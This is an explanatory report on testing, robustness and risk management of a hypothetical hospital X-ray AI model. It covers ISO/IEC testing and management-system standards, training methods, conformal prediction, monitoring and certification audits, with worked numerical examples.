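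A second series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers the testing of AI systems more broadly. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (November 2025), applies existing software testing standards to AI. Testers choose methods based on the risks they have identified, so a team worried about a model's performance would plan a separate stage for testing the model. This stage usually comes after checks on the data and before the team connects the model to the rest of the system. The document also describes periodic repeats of the initial model tests as essential once the system is in use. At the hospital, repeating the tests would have revealed the scanner problem only if somebody had added the new images to the test set.

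The other parts are less advanced. Part 3, on verification, includes the account of solvers above. ISO/IEC's committee withdrew the first final draft in October 2025, and ISO/IEC registered a second in February 2026. The US standards institute's shop still listed it as a draft in August. Part 7 will cover red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ISO/IEC registered that project in April 2025. Part 8 will cover systems that generate text from prompts, and ISO/IEC lists it as an approved project for which a working group has prepared a draft. Until Part 8 is finished, a hospital that buys a language model to draft radiology reports will have to write much of the test plan itself, including how many prompt wordings and repeated runs to try.

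## Reducing the risk and watching the deployed model

Suppose the developer has tested the X-ray model on the new scanner and measured a sensitivity of 80%, far below the limit of 92%. The developer could retrain the model, build a safeguard around it or warn hospitals not to use it with that scanner. Both the AI Act and older practice in product safety rank the warning last, even though it costs almost nothing.

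### Design first, warnings last

The European Commission's *Article 9* lists three kinds of measure for a high-risk system. The provider has to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it adds safeguards against the risks it can't eliminate. It also has to inform the organisations that use the system and, where appropriate, train them. For the new scanner, the measures might look like this:

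1. Design: the developer adds images from the new scanner to the training data and retrains the model.
2. Safeguard: the software reads the scanner type from each image file and refuses to score images from a type the developer hasn't tested. A radiologist reads those scans promptly instead.
3. Information: the instructions list the tested scanners and explain what to do before buying another.

The Act only implies that the list is an order of preference. The EU's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), has nearly the same list and requires manufacturers to apply it "in the following order of priority". A developer whose X-ray model counts as a medical device must therefore follow that order.

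Warnings come last because they work only if people act on them. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) points out that people may not notice a warning, may not understand it, or may understand it and carry on anyway. If 80% of hospitals read the developer's warning, 90% of those understand it and 70% of those act on it (invented figures), it protects patients at only about half the hospitals. The warning may also not reach the person making the decision, as when a radiologist reads the instructions but the purchasing department chooses the scanner. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US institute for workplace safety, similarly distinguishes removing a hazard or building in a barrier, which work without much human involvement, from work rules and protective equipment, which need constant effort from staff and supervisors.

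Companies still have reasons to prefer warnings. Laughery and Wogalter give the example of car seats that recline so far that the seat belt no longer works. A manufacturer could limit the angle, or stop the car from driving while the seat is down. Most manufacturers instead put a warning in the owner's manual, partly because they believe customers want the feature. The X-ray developer might likewise worry that a hospital with a new scanner won't buy software that rejects the scanner's images.

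A developer who follows this order may still need more than one measure. Laughery and Wogalter recommend a warning sign even on a fence around a power station. Likewise, the developer should still list the tested scanners after building the lock. A better design can also create a new hazard. Retraining on the new scanner's images might make the model worse on images from the old scanners, so the developer has to repeat the whole test.

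### Broader data, augmentation and adversarial training

The most direct design measure is to train on images from the new scanner. At the hospital, 2% of scans show disease, so the developer would need about 20,000 scans from other owners of the same type of scanner to get 400 diseased ones. Radiologists would have to label them all, and the developer would have to set some aside for testing.

Augmentation is a cheaper method, in which software adds altered copies of the existing training images, for instance with more contrast, and keeps their original labels. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared several augmentation methods on damaged images, images altered to fool the model, and unfamiliar images. Every method that kept some of its altered images close to the originals produced models that were more robust overall than those from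 ordinary training.

Adversarial training replaces the random alterations with the worst ones an attack can find:

minimise over θ: the average, over all training images, of max L(f(x + δ), y) for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, f for the model, x for an image, y for the right answer and δ for the change to the image. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. At each training step, the computer searches for a damaging change no larger than ε, then adjusts the model to withstand it. A seven-step search multiplies the computing needed for training by roughly eight.

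Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tested these methods on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. Adversarial training didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary X-rays but did on ultrasound, so a developer can't know in advance how much accuracy will be lost. It also didn't protect the X-ray model against a change of contrast, and only models trained on images with altered contrast performed well under that change. A method that combined augmentation with adversarial training came first or second in most comparisons, though it also slightly reduced accuracy on ultrasound.

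These results are encouraging for changes a developer can predict. But the test used the same kind of contrast change the models had trained on, and software produced that change, not a different scanner. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also cite a review of 516 studies of AI for medical images, in which fewer than 6% had tested their models on outside data. Much of the published accuracy in this field is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on a new scanner.

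Robustness methods that work on photographs may fail on other kinds of image. In *Anatomy of a failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained models to find tumours in prostate tissue, some using infrared images and others using ordinary stained slides of the same samples. The infrared images contain more information, yet the models that used them were right only 76% of the time, compared with 84% for those that used the slides. The infrared models relied almost entirely on overall colour, and removing all spatial detail from their images lowered their accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Leading robustness methods, mostly developed for photographs, didn't solve the problem.

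### Training for the worst cases

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. At the hospital, the model misses 8.75% of diseased scans on average, but 20% of those from the new scanner. To reduce the 20% miss rate, a developer can change what the training minimises.

One option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss in the worst share α of cases:

CVaR = the minimum over t of: t + (1/α) × the average of max(ℓ − t, 0)

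Here ℓ is the loss in one case, and t ends up as the cut-off between the worst share and the rest. Suppose each patient's loss is the chance of a miss on their scanner, so 300 patients have a loss of 5% and 100 have 20%. With α = 100%, the CVaR is the average loss, 8.75%. With α = 50%, it is 12.5%. With α = 25%, the worst share is the new scanner's patients, and the CVaR is 20%.

The method's main attraction is that the developer doesn't need to know which scanner took which image. But in practice, the training program uses only the loss on each scan. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the worst quarter contains all 35 misses, from both old and new scanners, and the CVaR is 35%. Training then focuses most on whichever scans are difficult, including any that are mislabeled.

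The other option names the groups in advance and minimises the loss of the worst one:

minimise over θ: the maximum, over all groups g, of the average loss in g

Suppose the developer can choose between the present model and one that misses 9% on the old scanners and 12% on the new one. Ordinary training would produce the present model, which misses 35 patients a year. Worst-group training would produce the other, which spreads the risk more evenly but misses 27 + 12 = 39 patients a year, four more.

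The alternative model looks worse for the current mix of patients, but it may be the better choice if that mix changes. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains that worst-group training is equivalent to preparing for the least favourable mix of groups. If the hospital replaced all its machines with the new type, the present model would miss 80 patients a year and the alternative would miss 48.

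*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports large gains from combining worst-group training with early stopping. An ordinary model that told blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities was right 94.8% of the time overall, but only 41.1% in its worst group. Worst-group training alone made no difference, because the network had learned the training photographs almost perfectly and its loss was close to zero in every group, leaving nothing to improve. When the researchers also stopped training early, the worst group's accuracy rose to 88.3% and the average fell to 91.8%. Across the paper's three tasks, average accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower with this combination than with ordinary training stopped equally early.

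### Results on harder tests

Later results have been less favourable. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. The table gives accuracy in the worst group when the developer had no group labels. Without those labels, the worst-group method could only treat each answer, such as "diseased" or "healthy", as a group.

| Data | Ordinary training | CVaR | Worst-group training |
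|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 50.2% | 74.7% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 68.0% | 67.4% |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 59.9% | 57.8% | 64.5% |

The methods helped most where one answer was rare or the training data contained a misleading shortcut. They helped little where one kind of patient was rare, and not at all where a group was missing from the training data. The X-ray model's training data had no images from the new scanner, so worst-group training before release would probably not have prevented the problem. Worst-group training becomes useful once the developer has some of those images.

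Yang and colleagues also found that models with better accuracy in the worst group tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning a larger share of their positive answers were wrong. For the hospital, this could mean more false alarms ahead of diseased patients in the queue. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved results for the worst group.

The method can help or harm, depending on how the groups are chosen. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex than the other. Balancing the data by sex didn't help, because the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were more common in one sex. In the paper's experiments, which imitated this situation, grouping patients by the cause of the error raised performance. Grouping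 them by sex, or by whatever attribute showed the performance gap, made the model worse than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments.

A developer should therefore find out why the model misses cases in the new scanner's images before using the scanner to define the training groups. If the cause is that more of its patients lie down for their X-rays, the groups should be "lying" and "standing".

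*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) warns that on small datasets the training can concentrate on a single hard group and neglect the rest. One group in its data, women with a particular lung cancer, had only five training scans. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023), one method improved results for the group it was meant to help, but another group then had the worst results. The makeup of the worst group can also change after release. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most methods lost accuracy, one of them by about 35%, when the mix of birds changed within the smallest group of a photograph collection.

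On this evidence, images from the new scanner would help the developer more than a cleverer training objective. Until the developer has those images, the hospital has to rely on safeguards.

### Abstention and conformal prediction

A model abstains when it gives no answer and passes the case to a person. It usually does so when its confidence is below a set level. This works if its confidence is low on the scans it gets wrong. On a new scanner it may be wrong with high confidence, so blocking the model by scanner type is safer than relying on its confidence.

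Conformal prediction is a way to attach a guarantee to a model's uncertainty. The model gives a set of possible answers instead of one. For the X-ray model, the set could be "diseased", "healthy" or both, and a scan with both would go to a radiologist. The common version works like this:

1. The developer takes some labelled scans that the model didn't train on, say 99.
2. For each, it calculates a score, 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
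3. For a target of 90%, it sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.7.
4. For a new scan, the set includes every answer whose score is 0.7 or less, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A scan that the model rates 60% diseased and 40% healthy gets both answers. One that it rates 95% healthy gets only "healthy".

If the new scans come from the same source as the 99, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is:

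P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

C(x) is the set for scan x, and δ is the error rate the developer allows, here 10%.

The guarantee is weak for the X-ray model because it is an average over all patients. Even a program that called every scan healthy would meet the 90% target. The developer can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off using only diseased scans, but this requires enough diseased scans. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found the same problem in skin images. Overall coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer) met its target, but coverage was too high for harmless moles and too low for melanoma.

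Prediction sets may also be of little use when there are only two possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a system could include the correct answer for 90% of patients by giving only the correct answer for 80% and both answers for another 10%, or by giving both answers for 90% and only the wrong one for the rest. Both systems meet the same guarantee, but the second sends nearly all patients to a radiologist.

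They also object to users' common practice of trusting the model whenever its set contains a single answer, because conformal prediction doesn't control how often those single answers are right. A developer who wants such a guarantee should instead use selective classification, which looks for a confidence level above which the model is right at a chosen rate. But if the model abstains on too many scans, too few are left to estimate its accuracy.

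### How the guarantee weakens

The promise of 90% depends on new scans resembling the calibration scans. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on language models, gives a formula for what is left when they don't:

coverage on the new data ≥ 1 − δ − ε − 1/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration cases, and ε bounds the effect of the shift. ε depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability in the old data and in the new data. With a 90% target, 99 calibration scans and ε = 0.25, the guarantee falls to 64%. If software could always tell from an image which machine had taken it, the distance would be 1 and the formula would guarantee nothing. Actual coverage may still be good, as it was in the paper's own tests.

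Coverage can fall far below its target when a medical model is used on patients from outside its training data. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models on tissue images from three clinics and tested them on images from two others. Coverage fell below its target, but returned to it after they recalculated the cut-off with 1,000 images from the new clinics. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, coverage was 22% to 25% in a new group of patients, against a target of 90%. Some of the models still gave nearly every patient a single answer, and that answer was wrong about three times in four.

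*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that good results before release did not guarantee good results later. Its systems' coverage ranged from 84% to almost 100% in validation, but from 12% to 100% on later data from the COVID-19 pandemic. Continually adjusting the cut-off restored coverage but made the prediction sets much less informative. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) tested a method that needs no labels from the new data. It reduced the loss of coverage but also made the sets larger.

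Larger sets send more of the hospital's scans to radiologists. If the repaired system gave both answers for nearly every scan from the new machine, the result would be much the same as switching the model off for that scanner, but would cost the hospital more.

### Human fallback and residual risk

Switching the model off is the simplest fallback. Suppose radiologists promptly read all 5,000 scans from the new scanner without the model and miss 10% of diseased cases on first reading (an invented figure). They would miss 10 patients where the model missed 20, so the hospital's total would fall from 35 missed patients a year to 25.

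This comes to about 14 scans a day, or roughly 40 minutes of work at three minutes each. The radiologists would have read these scans eventually, so the main drawback is that other patients wait longer.

The hospital could do better by keeping the flags as well. If the model and the radiologists made their mistakes independently, the radiologists would miss only 10% of the 20 patients the model missed, or two patients. The true figure is probably higher, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect, but it can't exceed 10 as long as the radiologists read just as carefully as they would without the flags. They could make sure of that by recording their own finding before they see the flag.

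| Arrangement on the new scanner | Misses there | Misses in the whole hospital | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20 | 35 | 8.75 |
| Radiologists alone | 10 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Both, with independent mistakes | 2 | 17 | 4.25 |
| What the hospital originally expected | 5 | 20 | 5 |

The last column again assumes that a quarter of missed patients come to serious harm. These harms are the residual risk. Article 9 requires both the risk from each hazard and the overall risk to be acceptable, so an assessor looks at both columns of misses. The article gives no method for judging what is acceptable, but it does require testing against thresholds that the provider has defined in advance.

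Radiologists alone reach 90% sensitivity on the new scanner, which is below the 92% limit for the model. The hospital may still accept this fallback for a few months, since it halves the misses and the only available alternative is worse. It should record this as a temporary exception with an end date. If it lowered the limit to 90% instead, the developer could later supply a model that was no better than the fallback. A radiologist using the flags could meet the limit if together they miss no more than eight patients.

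Safeguards bring risks of their own. Radiologists may tire, for example, and miss more cases on the old scanners. The draft European standard prEN 18228 seems to allow for such risks. According to the contents list published by iTeh Standards, the provider verifies each control measure, evaluates the risk that remains and checks that risk control is complete.

### What to watch after release

The judgement depends on figures that can change after release. Article 9 therefore requires the provider to check monitoring data for further risks. The medical device law is more explicit. Manufacturers have to consider whether experience after release changes the estimate of how often a hazard occurs and whether the risk is still acceptable, and amend their controls if necessary.

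The quickest signals come from the inputs, because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how images fall into bands before and after a change:

PSI = the sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 20% of images from the old scanners are dark, 60% medium and 20% bright, while 70% of the new scanner's images are dark, 25% medium and 5% bright. The PSI for the new scanner is 1.14, well above the 0.25 that a common rule of thumb sets for a large change. But if the hospital calculates one PSI for all its images, a quarter of which come from the new scanner, the result is only 0.08. This is below the usual warning level of 0.1, so nobody would investigate. Drift statistics, like test results, therefore need to be calculated separately for each scanner.

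A model may still be accurate on darker images, so drift in the images doesn't prove that its performance has fallen. Performance can also fall while the PSI is stable, because concept drift can change the right answers while the images stay the same.

The hospital can also count flags for each scanner. This reveals a problem if dark images lower all the model's scores, because false alarms then fall along with correct detections. But if false alarms stay at one in ten healthy scans, the new scanner would produce 585 flags a year at 95% sensitivity and 570 at 80%. That is a difference of just over one flag a month, which is too small to notice in a monthly count.

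Only outcome checks measure how many cases the model misses. Staff compare the model's flags with the final diagnosis, or label, which may arrive late. A radiologist's report takes days, a biopsy perhaps weeks, and a tumour overlooked by everyone may come to light a year later. Flagged patients tend to be diagnosed sooner, so early figures overstate the model's detection rate. Suppose the model has flagged 20 of 25 patients with the disease. If all 20 have been diagnosed, but only two of the five it missed, the hospital will calculate a detection rate of 91% (20 of 22) when the true rate is 80%.

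If only flagged patients get further tests, the misses may never appear. Rereading a random sample of unflagged scans would find some, but slowly. The new scanner produces about 4,430 unflagged scans a year, 20 of them from patients with the disease, so radiologists would have to reread more than 200, on average, to find one miss.

The kidney disease study recommends monitoring conformal coverage, the share of cases in which the model's prediction set contains the true diagnosis. It describes a drop from 97% to 22% as an immediate signal to the operator. A drop that large is a clear signal, but it is immediate only if diagnoses are available immediately, because coverage can't be calculated without them. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tries to avoid this delay by estimating the loss of coverage from unlabelled data.

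Monitoring also needs triggers, events that oblige somebody to rate a failure again. The hospital might use these:

- A department plans to install a type of scanner that isn't on the tested list.
- The PSI for any scanner exceeds 0.25.
- Confirmed misses on a scanner reach a set number.
- New guidance changes what counts as disease.
- The developer updates the model, or the hospital changes the software that prepares the images.

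Each trigger needs a named person who can restrict the model's use. The new scanner would have set off the first trigger before it took any images. Re-rating would then replace the assumed 5% miss rate with a range, and later with the measured 20%.

### An alarm rule for the new scanner

For the third trigger, the hospital has to choose how many misses will raise the alarm. It could, for example, raise the alarm if the model misses four or more of the first 25 confirmed cases from the new scanner.

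If sensitivity is still 95%, the chance of exactly k misses in 25 cases is:

P(k) = (number of ways to choose k cases from 25) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁵⁻ᵏ

The chances of zero, one, two and three misses are 27.7%, 36.5%, 23.1% and 9.3%. They add up to 96.6%, so the rule raises a false alarm 3.4% of the time. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the same calculation gives a 77% chance of an alarm. The scanner takes 100 scans a year of patients with the disease, so collecting 25 cases takes about three months, plus the wait for diagnoses.

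| Alarm at | False alarm at 95% sensitivity | Detects a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses | 12.7% | 90% |
| 4 or more misses | 3.4% | 77% |
| 5 or more misses | 0.7% | 58% |

A false alarm means some weeks of extra reading for the hospital, while a missed alarm leaves the model in use at 20 misses a year. A hospital could reasonably prefer to act at three misses. It could also wait for 50 cases and act at six misses, which detects the fall 95% of the time with 3.8% false alarms. But the model would miss about five more patients during the extra three months.

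Staff can act on the day of the fourth miss, even if it is only the tenth case, rather than wait for the 25th. This doesn't change the false alarm rate. They shouldn't treat the alarm as a measurement of sensitivity, though, because four misses in 25 suggest a sensitivity of 84% with an interval of about 65% to 94%. The right response is to start the fallback and collect more cases.

The rule is poor at detecting smaller drops in sensitivity. If sensitivity has fallen to 90%, already below the limit, the rule raises an alarm only 24% of the time. The absence of an alarm after three months is therefore weak evidence that the model meets its limit. If the hospital applies the rule to each new batch of 25, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises to about 13%.

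The hospital could collect the same 25 cases without putting patients at risk. For the first three months, the model would score the new scanner's images with its flags hidden from everyone, and radiologists would read every scan. Their reports would also quickly supply most of the diagnoses, both for cases the model caught and for those it missed.

Pooling cases would shorten this wait, too. If ten hospitals of this size had the same scanner and reported their cases to the developer, it would receive 25 in about nine days.

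## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires on paper and what its certificate shows

Ten hospitals can pool their cases only if each records the model's misses and someone at the developer has the job of adding them up. ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, covers arrangements like these. A company that meets its requirements can get a certificate, and a hospital choosing between two X-ray models might well prefer the one from a certified developer. The certificate would be evidence that the developer has a working process for managing risk, but it would not show how many diseased scans the model catches.

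The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), has seven main clauses, numbered 4 to 10. They follow a template that ISO also uses for quality and information security, so a company certified in either field already has much of the paperwork. CEN approved the text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but following it brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Risk assessment, treatment and impact assessment

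Clause 6 covers the design of the risk process and clause 8 its use, with ISO/IEC 23894 as optional guidance. The developer of the X-ray model first has to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then has three tasks:

1. Risk assessment (6.1.2). The developer defines a process for identifying risks, working out the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, estimating a realistic likelihood and comparing the result with its criteria. Repeated assessments have to be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". If two of its teams gave the same scanner failure risk priority numbers of 720 and 450, the process would need more work.
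2. Risk treatment (6.1.3). The developer chooses its measures and writes a plan. A designated manager has to approve the plan and accept the residual risk.
3. Impact assessment (6.1.4). The developer works out what the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to people and society. It has to consider the result in its risk assessment.

The developer chooses its own criteria. If they are loose enough and a manager signs a document accepting 20 missed patients a year on the new scanner, the developer may have met all these requirements. The signature still has some value if the document includes that number, because a named person then has to look at it.

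Clause 8 requires the organisation to repeat its assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. A new type of scanner surely counts as a significant change, but the hospital introduces it. If only the developer has a certificate, the hospital has no duty under the standard to reassess anything or to tell the developer. The developer can close this gap by requiring hospitals, in its contracts, to report new scanners. Such a rule would fit under the section of Annex A on relationships with customers.

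ISO/IEC 42001 follows the organisational tradition and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", good or bad. However, a note allows an organisation to use the definition common in its own sector, and gives as an example the product-safety definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards. A medical device company can therefore use a single risk rating throughout, based on harm to patients, as long as it states which definition it uses.

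### The statement of applicability

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Dhiman. The annex is "normative", meaning that it is part of the requirements, but an organisation does not have to adopt every control. It must decide which controls it needs, compare them with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any, and list the necessary ones in a statement of applicability, with a justification for each inclusion and exclusion. It can also add controls of its own.

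A hospital that only buys models could reasonably exclude the control on documenting how a model was designed. A developer would find it much harder to justify excluding the control on testing. BARR Advisory's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025), a summary by an audit firm, says that auditors check whether a company had good reason to exclude a control and whether it has put the rest into practice.

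An auditor judges those reasons largely by the company's own risk assessment. This is a weakness because the statement only has to reflect the risks the company has identified. The X-ray model's developer never identified a change of scanner as a risk, so its statement could look complete and well argued without any measure against the failure that later caused the misses.

The statement is still useful for a buyer to request, since it shows which controls the developer decided it didn't need. The developer only has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", so it may refuse. A hospital has more leverage if it asks before signing the contract.

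### The controls on testing and operation

Commercial lists of the Annex A controls contradict one another, but two crosswalks (tables that match one document's items with another's) agree on the titles of the controls that matter most for robustness. One is by NIST, and the other is *Crosswalk* by the AI Verify Foundation, the Singapore body behind an AI testing framework. The last column below gives examples of records the X-ray model's developer could keep.

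| Control | Title | Example for the X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.2 | AI system requirements and specification | Sensitivity of at least 92% on each type of scanner |
| A.6.2.3 | Documentation of AI system design and development | A list of the hospitals and scanners that supplied the training images |
| A.6.2.4 | AI system verification and validation | The test plan, the number of cases, the pass mark and the results |
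| A.6.2.5 | AI system deployment | A release plan that starts with a check of the test results |
| A.6.2.6 | AI system operation and monitoring | A count of confirmed misses per scanner, and the name of the person who acts on an alarm |

A.6.2.4 is the most important of these for robustness. Cyberday's *A.6.2.4*, a page by a compliance software company, paraphrases it as requiring documented procedures for the organisation's checks and explicit rules on how and when to use them. A developer that adopts the control must therefore follow documented procedures when it tests, but it can still choose an easy test, just as it can choose loose risk criteria.

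None of the titles of ISO/IEC 42001's 38 controls contains the word "robustness". The AI Verify Foundation matches the robustness items in its own testing framework to three groups of controls, which cover managing development, the system's life cycle and data. A company that assigns each group to a different department could end up with nobody responsible for robustness as a whole.

No clause or control in ISO/IEC 42001 sets a level of robustness or names a metric for it. The closest is clause 6.2, which requires an organisation to set its own AI objectives and make them measurable where practicable. Muhammad and colleagues, who built the CORTEX risk score, point out that the standard also doesn't list technical failure types or provide a way to score a system's exposure to risk. These omissions are deliberate. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management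 processes" and leaves each organisation to combine other frameworks and standards with its own experience.

### Performance evaluation and internal audit

Clause 9 requires an organisation to decide what it will monitor and measure, to audit itself and to have its top managers review the results. The clause is about "performance", which in the standard can mean the results of either the AI systems or the management system. According to a note, the context makes clear which meaning applies, which may be true of the standard but is less true of company reports. For example, if a developer reports that staff finished 98% of their risk reviews on time, a hurried reader could mistake this fact about the management system for one about the model.

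In an internal audit, the organisation's staff or somebody it hires checks whether people follow the standard and the organisation's own rules. Suppose the rules require a monthly count of flags for each scanner, and the auditor asks for the last 12 counts but finds only nine. This is a nonconformity, and the organisation has to deal with its cause, perhaps by giving the count to someone else to do.

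An audit is much less likely to reveal that a rule is missing. A developer whose procedures never mention scanner types can follow all of them and still miss the problem. Developers also have an incentive to keep their procedures vague. If they promise to test every scanner type separately, they risk a nonconformity each time they forget one, but it is hard to show that they have broken a promise of "appropriate testing". A good auditor would press them on what "appropriate" means, but the standard contains no figure to hold them to.

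*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics company, built a management system around an in-house AI assistant. The company first compared the standard with its existing systems, mainly the one for information security, and reused what it could. It also set up internal audits and a set of metrics for the assistant, which the paper presents as a starting point for other measures of performance and safety. This approach is probably typical, since a company with an information security system already has procedures for access and data but none for measuring how often a model is wrong.

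### How a company gets a certificate

A certification body carries out the audit, and a national accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent. The general rules for certifying management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, divide the first audit into two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2 they check whether the company does what its documents say, by interviewing staff, watching them work and reading records. The company has to correct any major nonconformity before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. The certificate is typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

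Auditors of AI management systems need some knowledge of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), adds requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, includes specific competence criteria for these bodies' staff because the market is new. An auditor with ten years' experience in information security, for example, may not notice that 95 catches in 100 is too small a sample to support a limit of 92%.

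The rules for certifiers came out 19 months after the standard, so the earliest certificates predate them. The draft European version of those rules, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), was open for public comment until October 2026. A buyer can ask which body issued a certificate, whether that body is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and when the last audit took place.

Auditors work from samples. Suppose the developer sells 12 models and the auditors examine three of them closely each year. If they chose at random, the X-ray model would have a one in four chance of being examined each year and a 58% chance of being examined at least once in three years. Auditors should favour riskier products, so a medical model's chances are probably better. In a close examination, they read the test plan, the results and the record of the decision, but they don't run the model on new scans.

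The certificate also has a scope, which the company sets by deciding what its management system covers. A developer could include its research department and leave out the team that installs software in hospitals, whose members might have heard about the new scanner. The company must document the scope, but a buyer who looks only at the logo on the developer's website won't see it.

### Evidence on whether certification helps

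There is a good case that certification improves practice. The hospital's trouble began partly because nobody had the job of retesting the model after a purchase, and a management system is a way of assigning such jobs and checking that people do them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* treats process controls and testing as complementary. The controls show who is accountable and let others trace what happened, while the tests supply the empirical evidence. A test result is of little use if nobody can find out which version of the model was tested.

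Direct evidence of the standard's effects is scarce. Muhammad and colleagues cite research indicating that adopting the standard can improve how organisations govern AI and prepare for digital change, but these outcomes don't include how often their models make mistakes. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, calls the evidence on adoption thin, since accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025.

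There is also reason to expect modest results for a product like the X-ray model, because its failures affect patients whom others treat and may take a year to appear. A process for learning from mistakes will probably work less well when the developer rarely hears about them.

The argument against relying on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is that it describes the organisation rather than an individual AI system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) makes this distinction by comparing the standard with the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire that an assessor uses to collect evidence on the technical characteristics of a single AI system. An assessor using it could conclude that the X-ray model is unsuitable for the new scanner, while an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could conclude only whether the developer followed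 a proper process in deciding if it was suitable.

Suppose a certified developer's model catches 80% of diseased scans on a hospital's scanner and an uncertified developer's model catches 94%. If both figures come from reasonably large tests, the hospital should prefer the second model for now. The certificate matters more for what happens later, such as whether the developer will notice when an update makes the model worse. Certified developers may have better models on average, but nobody seems to have tested this yet.

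### CEDAR-42001 and the invented robot company

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, tried to quantify the difference between meeting the standard and having strong evidence that the work done to meet it is effective. They divided clauses 4 to 10 into 159 requirements, with one audit question for each, and applied the questions to Meridian Robotics, an invented company that develops and runs autonomous mobile robots.

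The researchers wrote Meridian's records themselves and made them uneven on purpose. The company has an independent emergency stop and has checked its robots' stopping distances. But it doesn't monitor how well its AI models perform in service, and the scope of its management system excludes the network that carries the stop messages. Its statement of applicability also lists some controls as in place with no support in its operating records.

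An assessor's answers to the questions led to two ratings, the first of which was an ordinary audit finding. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions (89.9%). It had eight minor and seven major nonconformities, and it met one other requirement with an opportunity for improvement.

The assessor's second rating, for assurance, scored each practice from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. To count as "high assurance", a practice had to average at least 2.5 on three of them: monitoring, improvement, and coordination between the parts of the system. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers (34.3%) reached that level.

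A similar gap could easily arise at the developer of the X-ray model. Suppose its rules require a yearly review of the model and staff hold one every year, but the review considers only a few figures, seldom leads to any change and never includes the hospitals. Staff would have followed the rules, but an assessor might score the review 2 for monitoring, 1 for improvement and 1 for coordination, for an average of 1.3, which counts as low.

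The size of the gap depends on the formula. When Surve and colleagues raised the threshold from 2.5 to 2.75, the share with high assurance fell to 22.4%. When they averaged all five dimensions instead of three, it rose to 46.2%. Most of the conforming answers did not reach high assurance under any version they tried.

Surve and colleagues make clear that none of these percentages can be applied to real companies, because they describe a set of documents the researchers wrote. A single analyst divided the standard into questions, and nobody has tested whether two assessors would give the same scores. A low score means there is little evidence of monitoring or improvement, but the practice itself may still work.

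The result is also hard to apply to certificates, because Meridian has seven major nonconformities and a certification body would have to refuse it a certificate until it corrected them. Those corrections might well raise some of its assurance scores too. The study therefore describes a company that conforms on most points but has weak evidence for many of them, rather than a certified company with weak evidence.

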